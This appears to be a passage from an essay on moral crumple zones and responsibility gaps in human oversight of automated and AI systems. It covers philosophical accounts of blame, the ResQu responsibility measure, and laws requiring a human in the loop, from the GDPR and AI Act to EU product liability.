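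Sparrow also considered blaming the officer. He objected that officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). He was describing a moral crumple zone nine years before Elish presented the idea.

Matthias's argument would probably clear the port's monitor of blame, because she cannot check the software properly in two seconds, but it is a much weaker defence of the port. Nobody could have predicted that the software would fail with this particular truck, but the managers knew that it would fail about ten times a shift. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistic because it is no guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible. But it is more useful than he allows. A company that sends out trucks with bad brakes can't predict which of them will crash either, and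 it is still to blame when one does.

A real responsibility gap would require a safer port. Suppose the software made one mistake in ten million decisions, the managers had fenced off the routes, and the trucks killed far fewer people than human drivers had. A death there might be nobody's fault. People already live with accidents that are nobody's fault, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap is not necessarily a problem. That seems right for the safer port, provided that someone still compensates the victim's family.

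### Knowledge, control and a fair chance

Elish's argument implies that someone at the original port deserves the blame, but that people will probably blame the monitor instead. Testing this requires criteria for deciding who deserves blame. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, by researchers at the University of York, provides them by separating causal, role and moral responsibility.

Its test for causal responsibility is easy to pass. A person's conduct is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring about the outcome. The monitor meets this test because pressing the button would have saved the docker. The programmers, the manager who chose two seconds, and the docker himself also meet it. The test does not rank these causes.

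Role responsibility depends on whether the employer assigned a reasonable job. The York researchers say a role should be clear, suited to its context, practically achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The monitor's duty is clear enough, but it is much less certain that anyone could achieve it, because she must judge a new route about every half minute over an eight-hour shift, and almost all the routes are safe.

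Moral responsibility has two stages, attribution and blame. An outcome is attributable to a person if she caused it voluntarily and could practically have acted otherwise (the control condition), and could reasonably have foreseen it (the knowledge condition). She deserves blame only if she also fell short of a duty or a general standard of care. If a role has to be achievable, blame also requires a fair opportunity to fulfill it, because a person does not fall short by failing to do something she had no real chance of doing.

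How much blame the monitor deserves depends on what happened in those two seconds:

| What happened | Knowledge | Control | Fair opportunity | Blame she deserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her screen showed an empty route | No | Only in the sense that the button worked | No | None |
| The docker was visible, but she missed him late in the shift | Perhaps | Barely | Doubtful | Little |
| She was watching a film | Yes, if she had looked | Some | In part | Some |
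| She saw him but did not press, because managers penalise needless stops | Yes | Yes | Yes, under pressure | A good deal, shared with the managers |

Someone who knew only that the monitor "failed to press the button" could not tell these versions apart. People who do the job seem to recognise the difference. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing an AI felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice.

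If the screen showed an empty route, or the docker was visible only briefly at the end of a long shift, the managers are much better candidates for blame than the monitor, because they had months to find out whether two seconds was enough. But even if the monitor is blameless, someone still has to show that the managers knew about the danger and could have reduced it. In most real ports they probably could have, and there Elish's view is right. At the safer port, that view would lead people to look for a culprit who did not exist.

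The conditions are harder to apply to a company. *What's my role?* (2024) uses the York approach on the Tempe crash. It finds Vasquez blameworthy for failing to monitor the road and holds Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture. But it treats Uber's inadequate risk analysis as possibly involuntary, because the division was under pressure to deliver and feared for its existence. This is too generous, since commercial pressure is not duress. If such pressure excused employers, they would deserve blame for very few accidents, and more of the blame would fall on their staff.

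### The case for making operators answer

Several philosophers have tried to close the gap by assigning responsibility to a person in the right role. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposed that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for a military robot in advance, which they called a "blank check". Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argued that the military chain of command could settle who is responsible. Both proposals suit a general better than a shift worker, who has little say over the machine and may not be able to afford to refuse the job.

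Kiener (2024) gives the best recent defence in *AI and Responsibility*, where he separates answering for a harm from deserving blame for it. In his view, a person is "strictly morally answerable" for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she was not at fault. His model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. A driver who shrugged this off would seem callous. The child's parents have a right to ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control.

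To explain why, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when people fail to do something they had reason to do, the same reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had reason to keep pedestrians safe. Having failed, he should do the next best thing, which includes explaining himself, because refusing would add disrespect to the harm. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive, but offers it as the best explanation of what the driver owes.

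On AI, he concludes the opposite of Matthias, that there is an "abundance" of responsibility. Engineers, testers, regulators, managers and users can all contribute to an accident, and all have a duty to guard against it. This creates a dilemma, because holding all of them to account is impossible in practice, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. A moral crumple zone forms when people escape the dilemma by blaming whoever was nearest the accident.

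Kiener's view sensibly implies that the monitor at the port should explain what she saw and did, and that the docker's family should not assume she was at fault. Her account could also help find the cause, as the Tyler operator's memory of her Therac-25 keystrokes did. But the managers and programmers owe the family an account too, and theirs would probably explain more.

Kiener's view is weaker on the details of a monitor's job. He sets aside responsibility for omissions, although a monitor nearly always contributes to an accident by not acting. He also lists staying alert to take control "whenever necessary" among the duties of people who use self-driving cars, whereas the York researchers give instant takeover as an example of an unrealistic duty. If they are right, the monitor still has to watch the screen but is not obliged to catch every mistake, and that distinction matters a great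 deal in deciding what she has to answer for.

Defenders of this view can also point to its effects. Kiener thinks making people answer encourages them to take care, and it probably does for a monitor who is tempted to watch a film. But a monitor who is already doing her best can respond only by pressing the button more often, which may or may not make the port safer. The managers can lengthen the two seconds, slow the trucks or put up a fence. Incentives are therefore a better reason to make the managers answer than to make the monitor answer.

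Kiener's later work takes a similar view. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents that carry out long tasks in many small steps. Approving each step would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and reviewing only the overall pattern may reveal the harm too late. So they want whoever deploys an agent to set its rules in advance, including when it must hand a decision back, then inspect what it did and revise the rules. In their example, a research leader whose agent replies to her correspondence is answerable for the harm it does, even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. By this reasoning, the port's managers should answer for the harm before the monitor does, because the monitor had no such opportunity.

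Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives a different reason for wanting a human to answer for a decision. When someone's life or liberty is at stake, she argues, respect for that person requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision, even if the machine would have decided correctly. This is a good argument for having a judge who thinks about the case, but a poor one for the port's arrangement, in which the monitor would answer for a decision she hardly made.

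### ResQu: measuring the operator's share

If an operator's control is so limited, it would help to know how limited. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human's share of causal responsibility with information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. Their formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

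- **Z** is the action that finally happens, such as a truck going or staying.
- **Y₁ … Yₘ** are the automation's measurements of its surroundings.
- **Yₐ** is its analysis, the probability it gives to each possible situation.
- **Yₛ** is the action it selects.
- **H** is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of each possible action z. For two possible actions, it is 0 if the same one always happens and 1 if both are equally likely.
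- **The vertical bar** means "given", so the top line is the uncertainty about the action that remains, on average, for someone who knows everything the automation measured, concluded and selected.

The model assumes that any remaining uncertainty comes from the human. Dividing that uncertainty by the total gives a share between 0 and 1. When software displays a simple recommendation, Y, and the human's choice, X, determines the outcome, the formula reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X).

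Suppose that in a typical shift at the port, the decisions turn out like this:

| | Monitor holds the truck | Monitor lets it go | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software displays "go" | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Software displays "hold" | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Overall, the monitor chooses "hold" 24 per cent of the time and "go" 76 per cent, which gives H(X) = 0.795 bits. When the software displays "hold", she always chooses "hold", so no uncertainty remains. When it displays "go", she stops 5 per cent of the trucks, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty. The software displays "go" in 80 per cent of decisions, so H(X | Y) = 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.229 bits. Her share is 0.229 / 0.795, or about 29 per cent.

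If she always followed the software, anyone who knew what it displayed would also know what she would do, so H(X | Y) and her share would both be 0.

Even if the software is right 99 per cent of the time, whether it is rational to follow it every time also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that six of the monitor's 40 stops prevent a collision and 34 are needless. Stopping on suspicion is then worthwhile if a collision is more than about six times as bad as a needless stop, which it plainly is if trucks can kill people.

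Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found a real job in which following every alert was rational. In an Israeli cheese factory, an alert signals that a milk container is empty, and the control-room operator starts an automatic wash. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and then the wash ruins the remaining milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Checking a container takes fifteen minutes and costs 750 shekels if the alert was true. The operators think they can judge from memory whether a container is empty about nine times in ten. But false alerts are so rare that an alert the operator suspects is still 99.8 per cent likely to be true. By these figures, washing after a suspect alert would cost about 11 shekels on average, and checking would cost about 750. The best policy is to obey every alert, so the operator's share of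 responsibility is zero.

The researchers then described an incident in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. A control room operator thought the operator in the incident had little responsibility. The shift supervisor thought he was fully responsible because he could have called the supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier. The finance and quality managers mostly agreed with the supervisor. Only five people took part, but their disagreement is easy to understand, because the supervisor was judging one alert after learning that it was false, while the operator had to deal with well over a hundred a day.

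Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that classifies targets, with a human who has the final say over every attack. The human's share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent once the automation is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects. The share rises again if the human weighs the possible mistakes very differently from the designers, because they then have reason to disagree with a more accurate machine. A laboratory study in Douer and Meyer (2019), *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, also implied that people working with a far more capable system have only a small share, even if their formal role is major.

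A small share does not show that a person deserves little blame. At the port, a monitor who slept through her shift and one who had good reason to trust the software would both score zero, because the software alone would determine what happened. A monitor who stopped 5 per cent of the "go" trucks at random would score 29 per cent, the same as one who stopped as many because she saw something in the way. The formula measures how far her choices depart from the software's, whether or not she had a reason for them.

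The score is also an average over many decisions, so it is of little use in judging what happened on the evening the docker died. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) added measures for single past events, but these too measure causal responsibility. ResQu also divides responsibility between a human and a machine, so it gives no separate share to the manager who chose the two seconds. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) comes closer to measuring blameworthiness, because it compares what a person did with an alternative and takes account of what each party could be expected to know. Someone still has to do the hard part, which is deciding what a tired monitor should have known.

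### How the human's answer enters the computation

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, ask instead at what point a human can affect what the machine produces. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine from computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot work out. An oracle machine pauses during a calculation, sends a question to an outside source and continues with the answer. Here the human is the outside source. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, so a request for an opinion that the machine then ignores does not count. The power to stop the machine does not count either.

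| Arrangement | Real questions | What it could look like at the port | Name in computability theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the human can only stop the process | The monitor presses a button to hold a truck | Total function |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end; the answer is the output | The software offers several routes and she picks one | Many-one reduction |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The software asks her about obstacles and priorities while it plans the route | Turing reduction |

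The boundaries are less clear in practice. A single choice at the end could in principle replace twenty yes-or-no questions, but the human would have to choose from more than a million options.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction for safety, because it gives the human more influence and the questions reveal something about what the machine is doing. But the more often human and machine exchange answers, the harder it is to tell whose contribution led to the harm. Trivial monitoring makes the human's part easy to identify but leaves the machine's reasoning hidden. They conclude that the trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it is unavoidable.

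"Unavoidable" is too strong, since they argue for the trade-off in words and do not derive it from the mathematics. Their machine is deterministic, so an investigator who had all the human's answers could rerun it with one answer changed and see whether the output changed. This would reveal a good deal, though not everything, because a person who had given one different answer might have given different ones later.

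The trade-off also shows how a moral crumple zone can form. The port's records would show that the software displayed "go" and the monitor did nothing. Of everyone involved, she would be the easiest to connect to the death, although her job gave her the least influence over the system. That connection alone would not make her deserve blame. Chiodo and colleagues similarly warn against using the human as a scapegoat, unless that person was malicious or seriously negligent.

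They classify Uber's car in Tempe as trivial monitoring because the safety driver could brake or take the wheel but could not otherwise change the system's decisions. The label is misleading if it suggests that Vasquez had little power, since braking was all the situation required. The classification describes a person's place in a computation but not how long she has to act. In the theory an oracle answers instantly, and ResQu also leaves out time, so neither method can represent the monitor's two-second limit, which is the most important fact at the port.

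For involved interaction, where nobody can separate the human's contribution from the machine's, Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British asbestos cases. Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and nobody could prove whose fibres had caused the workers' fatal cancer. The courts made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure at its workplace. A similar rule could compensate the victims of an AI system without making one person fully liable. But while courts could estimate asbestos exposure from a worker's employment history, nobody has an equally practical way to measure how much a human and a machine each contributed to a shared decision.

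## Laws that require a human in the loop, 2015–2026

Many laws on automated decisions try to protect people by requiring a human to take part. If that human has enough time, information and authority, the requirement can prevent a good deal of harm. If not, the law may create a moral crumple zone, much as the pilot-in-command rule did, by putting someone in charge of decisions that software actually makes.

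Suppose software at a benefits agency assesses claims, and an officer must approve or change each result before it takes effect. She handles 400 results a day, which leaves her about a minute for each, but checking a file properly takes ten minutes. The software gets 5 per cent of the results wrong, or about 20 a day. When she approves a mistake, the agency will record that a human made the decision.

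### Article 22 and the token human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If organisations rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

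Because of the word "solely", an organisation could put a human at the end of the process and argue that Article 22 no longer applied. European regulators anticipated this. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a paper from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes their guidance that organisations cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". The guidance also requires the human to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

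In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it, even though the lender made the formal choice.

By this reasoning, a court might well find that the benefits officer's one-minute approvals don't count as human involvement. The claimant could then rely on Article 22. The finding would also help the officer, because it would establish that she had not really made the decision. But somebody has to bring a case first, and until then the agency can treat the decision as hers.

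Britain has since replaced Article 22 with looser rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most fully automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, and it counts a decision as fully automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". According to the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, people who help to design or configure software that scores job applicants are not meaningfully involved in the decisions it leads to. The ICO also says that an employer that relies on human involvement must apply it to every candidate, including those with low scores. This is sensible, because candidates whom the software has marked down most need someone to look at their applications.

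Some American states require less. According to the US Social Science Research Council, a 2025 Virginia law bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some "human involvement". A Kentucky law from the same year makes human review depend on the risk and how the AI is used.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is more specific about what the human needs. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop these systems. They must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the amended text, this means enabling the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

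- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to "assign human oversight to natural persons", meaning individuals, who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep each system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must tell the provider and stop using it.

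Article 26 does not require a deployer to name the people who oversee a system. The Act comes closest to requiring this for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the system's logs must record who they were. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are probably the uses where a false match would do the most damage.

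Article 14 would have improved the control room at Three Mile Island, where the operators had no light showing the valve's actual position. But neither article limits how many decisions a person must review, or requires anyone to show that reviewers catch mistakes. The benefits officer could have a clear display, an override button and a day's course on automation bias, and still have only a minute to review each claim.

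Time is arguably part of the "necessary support", and regulators should read it that way. The requirement on automation bias could even count against the operator. If the agency has trained her to watch for the bias, it can cite that training when she misses something, even though the training gives her no more time.

The Act at least fines organisations rather than the human overseer. Providers and deployers that breach these duties can face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so a benefits agency may face a small fine or none.

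These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the duties for standalone systems, such as those used in employment, education and law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes access to essential services in this group. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, start on 2 August 2028.

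### From Jones to Green

Legal scholars had doubts about such rules well before the AI Act. In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, Jones (2015) applied Bainbridge's idea of ironies to lawmakers. She examined three areas where the law had taken a human out of the loop (railway safety, police searches and traffic enforcement) and two where it had put one in (the rules on automated phone calls and an earlier European version of Article 22).

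Jones concluded that both approaches tended to leave the value that lawmakers wanted to protect more exposed than before. In her view, lawmakers had concentrated on what the machine could do and neglected how the human and the machine depended on each other. She advised that the law "must not mess with a well-formed loop".

She used a 2005 chess tournament to show what such a loop could achieve. Two amateurs with computers beat a supercomputer and teams of grandmasters because they worked better with their machines. Chess programs now gain little from human help, but the example still supports her point that the process matters as much as the abilities of the human and the machine. Her proposed principles therefore include detecting and correcting errors, and comparing what happens when designers move a task from the human to the machine or back.

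Jones's argument is broad, and five examples cannot show how often such laws fail. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the software, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green thought that they all relied on the assumption, made without much evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

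Green makes two claims that need separate assessment. The first is that people oversee algorithms poorly. He cites studies in which people deferred to bad advice, overruled good advice, and had trouble telling the two apart. Explanations of the algorithm's output did not reliably help. The benefits officer could therefore approve a wrong refusal or overturn a correct result.

The evidence for this is strong and agrees with what Bainbridge wrote about monitoring in 1983. But it doesn't show that people are equally bad at every kind of oversight. Someone who screens hundreds of similar results has a much harder job than someone who investigates a single complaint.

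Green's other claim is that oversight rules make faulty or controversial systems look legitimate and help the vendors and agencies behind them escape accountability. In support, he cites Elish, who described how blame reaches the operator after an accident. Green's argument concerns an earlier stage, when the promise of an operator can persuade people to accept the system.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score the judge had seen before sentencing him, because the company kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, with written warnings about its limits, partly because the score did not determine the sentence and the judge could depart from it. The judge's discretion therefore helped keep the program in use, even though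 neither the judge nor the defendant could examine it.

Chiodo and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) that bears on both of Green's claims. Participants were more willing to use an automated system when a human was in the loop, but the human's changes could make the results less accurate. If that holds more widely, oversight can increase people's confidence in a system while making its results worse.

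Still, the claim about accountability has less evidence than the claim about poor oversight. To test it, researchers would have to compare similar agencies with and without oversight rules and see whether the rules led agencies to adopt worse software or let more vendors avoid paying for harm. Some agencies would probably have bought the software anyway, and without the rules nobody would have been there to overrule it.

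### Why lawmakers want the human there

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, accept much of this criticism but think lawmakers often have not decided what the human is for. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice something an algorithm does badly and add a human who does it well, expecting to get the best of both. But the combined system has weaknesses of its own, such as the handoff problem, and may perform worse than either alone.

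They identify a range of roles that a human might have in such a system. Five of these would apply to the benefits officer, and each would require something different from the agency:

| Role | What the officer would do | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch wrong decisions | Time and information that the software lacks |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the result | An account of how the software reached it |
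| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | A conversation with the claimant |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Real power over it |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Permission to be slow |

At 400 decisions a day, she cannot do any of these properly. She may still end up with the accountability role, because the agency can give it to her just by putting her name on the file.

Dividing the job this way helps show which arguments for human oversight are worth keeping. People catch errors that automation misses, as the new arrival at Three Mile Island did. At an appeal, a claimant can give the officer information that the software did not have, such as that last month's high income was a single overtime payment. The officer then has a reason to look closely at one case, which is a very different task from watching for rare mistakes. A claimant may also reasonably want to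 explain herself to someone who can understand what losing the money would mean, even if the result stays the same.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can happen when an agency removes human checks. From 2015 the government used software to compare welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records. The software spread a year's earnings evenly over every fortnight, which gave wrong results for anyone whose income varied. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies, but under the scheme recipients had to disprove the debts themselves. Hundreds of thousands of people received demands for money they did not owe, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

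Staff with the time to ask for payslips and the authority to reject the average would have prevented many of the false debts. Adding staff alone would not have been enough, because officials ordered to apply the same averaging would have reached the same wrong totals.

The better conclusion from Green's evidence is that lawmakers should stop assuming that oversight works, but not abandon it altogether. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, defines meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions". An agency could meet every requirement in Article 14 and still fall short of this definition.

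### Time, information and authority

One remedy is to set conditions that a reviewer's job must meet before it counts as oversight. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took this approach to automated decisions in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. The committee wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop was not enough. It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view, rather than simply adopting the software's.

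In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) adds that a reviewer must have permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. Crick is the chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but was writing in a personal capacity. He proposes three tests: controllability, authority and contestability. For the first two, the reviewer needs time, information, a working means of intervention, and an employer whose rules allow her to use it. For contestability, the person affected needs to know that AI was involved, understand enough to challenge its part in the decision, and have somewhere effective to take the challenge. Crick argues that if any of these is missing, having a human in the loop can hide that the organisation has delegated the decision to the machine.

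The benefits officer would fail on controllability because she has one minute to do a ten-minute job. She might also fail on authority if her managers treat every changed decision as a delay. Her claimants' ability to contest a result would depend on what the agency's letters tell them.

If she spent ten minutes on each file, she could check 42 in a seven-hour day, so the agency would need nearly ten officers to do what she does now. The extra salaries would probably use up most of the savings that led it to buy the software.

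The agency could use her time differently. If she picked 42 files at random and checked them thoroughly, she would find about two of the day's 20 errors. If the software could rank its results by how doubtful they were, and half the errors fell among the 40 most doubtful, she could find up to ten by checking those 40. The other 360 decisions would be openly automated, and any claimant who objected would get a proper human review.

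This arrangement could catch far more errors than a glance at every file, but it fits poorly with rules that favor human involvement in each decision. Those rules give an agency a legal reason to spread the officer's attention thinly, so that it can describe all 400 decisions as human ones. A law that promoted honesty would let the agency automate the 360 if it could justify doing so, and require it to disclose that it had.

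Another weakness of such conditions is that an organisation can often satisfy them on paper. An agency can write a policy that gives its officers full authority and adequate time, and an inspector who reads it may never learn about the daily target.

### Proof before deployment

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. This would move the burden of proof away from the people harmed by mistakes.

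The benefits agency could run a fairly simple test. It could have officers review a day's worth of old claims at the normal pace, using claims whose correct outcomes it already knew, and count the errors before and after review. Suppose the software makes 20 mistakes, and an officer corrects 5 of them but changes 7 correct results to wrong ones. That leaves 22 wrong decisions, two more than the software made alone. With these results, the agency could not honestly call her a safeguard against error.

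The agency could also use a trial to learn what to change. It could repeat the trial with 40 claims a day instead of 400, or show officers the evidence before the software's answer, and keep whichever version left the fewest mistakes. It should also weigh the mistakes by their consequences, because wrongly stopping someone's rent money is usually worse than wrongly paying a small amount.

People who know they are in a trial tend to pay attention, but their attention may fade over months of routine work, as it did among Uber's safety drivers. The agency would therefore have to keep testing after the launch. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray scans that baggage screeners see.

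The agency could also misuse the results. If the officer finds only 5 of the 20 errors, her score mainly reflects how the agency designed the job, but a manager could put it in her personnel file. A rule that requires testing should probably also forbid agencies to discipline staff for failing a task that most of their colleagues also fail.

Even with these problems, requiring proof before deployment is clearly better than the AI Act's approach to oversight. Other parts of the Act require providers to test high-risk systems, but Article 14 focuses on giving overseers the means to act. Evidence of what overseers achieve with those means would be much more useful to a regulator.

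### Review by institutions

If the agency ran the trial, it would still be judging its own system. Green therefore wants a public, democratic review of the agency's case, with the power to refuse approval. Crootof and colleagues similarly recommend regulating the whole system of people and software. The UK committee proposes an AI Bill and an independent regulator. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before use. Everyone in the supply chain would have to check for such harm, with duties that vary by their role and the seriousness of the risk.

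A reviewing body could see patterns that the benefits officer cannot. She might notice an odd refusal on Monday and a similar one on Thursday without connecting them. A regulator with the agency's full records could discover that the software made most of its mistakes about people with irregular hours. It could also ask questions outside her authority, such as whether the agency needs the software, whether one minute is enough, and what the vendor knew about the error rate.

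This would put responsibility closer to the people who made the important choices. But approval can also give false reassurance, as regulators' certification of the speed probes on Flight 447 showed, and Green makes the same criticism of human oversight. An understaffed regulator could end up in the officer's position, with more applications than it has time to read. Once it had approved a system, the vendor and the agency could both shift blame to the regulator. Approval would be more meaningful if it expired after a fixed period or a major software change, and if the regulator had to publish the evidence behind it.

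### Liability for the makers of software

Lawmakers can also make the developer pay for the harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights thought that large technology companies had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have less money and are not in the best position to spot the risks. The committee held that responsibility should rest with those best able to prevent harm. Similar reasoning would favour blaming Uber or Airbus before an operator.

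The EU will soon do part of this for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new one includes software, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

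Victims have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the victim shows that whatever it presumes is likely. While the maker still controls the software, it can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update or by the lack of a security update.

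Two provisions bear directly on moral crumple zones. First, the maker owes the victim no less when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If a defect causes hospital software to recommend a dangerous dose and a nurse fails to notice, the maker still owes the patient full compensation, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital later. Second, the maker cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the victim. This removes some of the protection that Nissenbaum described as ownership without liability.

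In such a case, the maker might still argue that the software was not defective because it gave clear warnings and left the final decision to a professional. The court would then have to decide how much safety people were entitled to expect from the software. Expecting a nurse to check each dose seems fair only if she has the time and information to do so.

The directive would do little for the benefits claimant. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, and discrimination or a breach of privacy alone is not enough to support a claim. Someone who wrongly loses three months of benefits has mainly lost money. She could appeal, and perhaps claim compensation under the GDPR if the agency had broken it, but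 that claim would normally be against the agency, not the company that wrote the software.

A separate EU proposal would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI when somebody was at fault, but the European Commission dropped it in 2025. For financial harm, an agency's best protection is probably its contract with the vendor. A large agency could insist that the vendor pay for errors above an agreed rate. A small council has less bargaining power, an imbalance the UK committee complained about.

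Britain is no longer bound by EU directives. Its own law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, defines a product as "any goods or electricity" and does not mention software.

Liability works best where the harm is large, physical and easy to trace to a defect. The benefits agency makes many small financial mistakes, few of which would be worth a lawsuit, so testing the system before it goes live would protect more claimants than liability would. Testing would also help the officer most, because the agency would learn, before anyone had a reason to blame her, that she could not do the job.

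The UK government had two months to answer the committee. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments. The campaign group and others have since written to the prime minister to complain.

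## Clinicians, soldiers and staff who answer for AI agents, 2020–2026

British product law does not clearly cover software, so a patient harmed by a medical AI's advice will usually find it easier to sue the doctor who followed it than the company that made the AI. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares this doctor to a heat sink, which draws heat away from a machine. A liability sink takes on legal liability that would otherwise reach a system's makers or owners. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at Bradford's hospital trust, listed being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests. The term is similar to Elish and Hwang's "liability sponge".

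### One recommendation, from vendor to claim

In their example, software that advises on treating diabetes recommends insulin for a man whose doctor would otherwise have waited. She accepts the advice, his blood sugar falls too low, and he collapses and breaks a hip.

The vendor trained the software on too few patients of the patient's ethnic background, so its advice is less accurate for him. The vendor sells it as support for clinicians rather than as a diagnostic tool, because this gets it to market faster and more cheaply. The hospital then buys the software and decides how to train the staff. NHS England requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision, and warns that the professional may be legally accountable for it.

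The doctor can accept the software's recommendation or make her own decision. She doesn't know about the gap in the training data, and the software's confident answer may lead her to doubt her own correct judgement. She could decide before looking at the recommendation, but this only helps when it agrees with her decision.

The patient then has several possible claims:

| Whom he could sue | What he would have to show | Main difficulty |
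|---|---|---|
| The doctor | She was negligent and this harmed him | Fewer than for the other claims |
| The hospital, as her employer | The same | None beyond the claim against her |
| The hospital, for its own failings | It trained staff badly, for example | He needs evidence about how the hospital works |
| The vendor | The software was a defective product | Software alone may not count as a product, and finding the defect takes costly experts |

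The patient's lawyer will probably sue the doctor and the hospital that employs her, since the hospital can afford to pay. The doctor could ask the vendor to contribute, but she would first have to show that the vendor was also liable, and the vendor's contract may rule out such claims.

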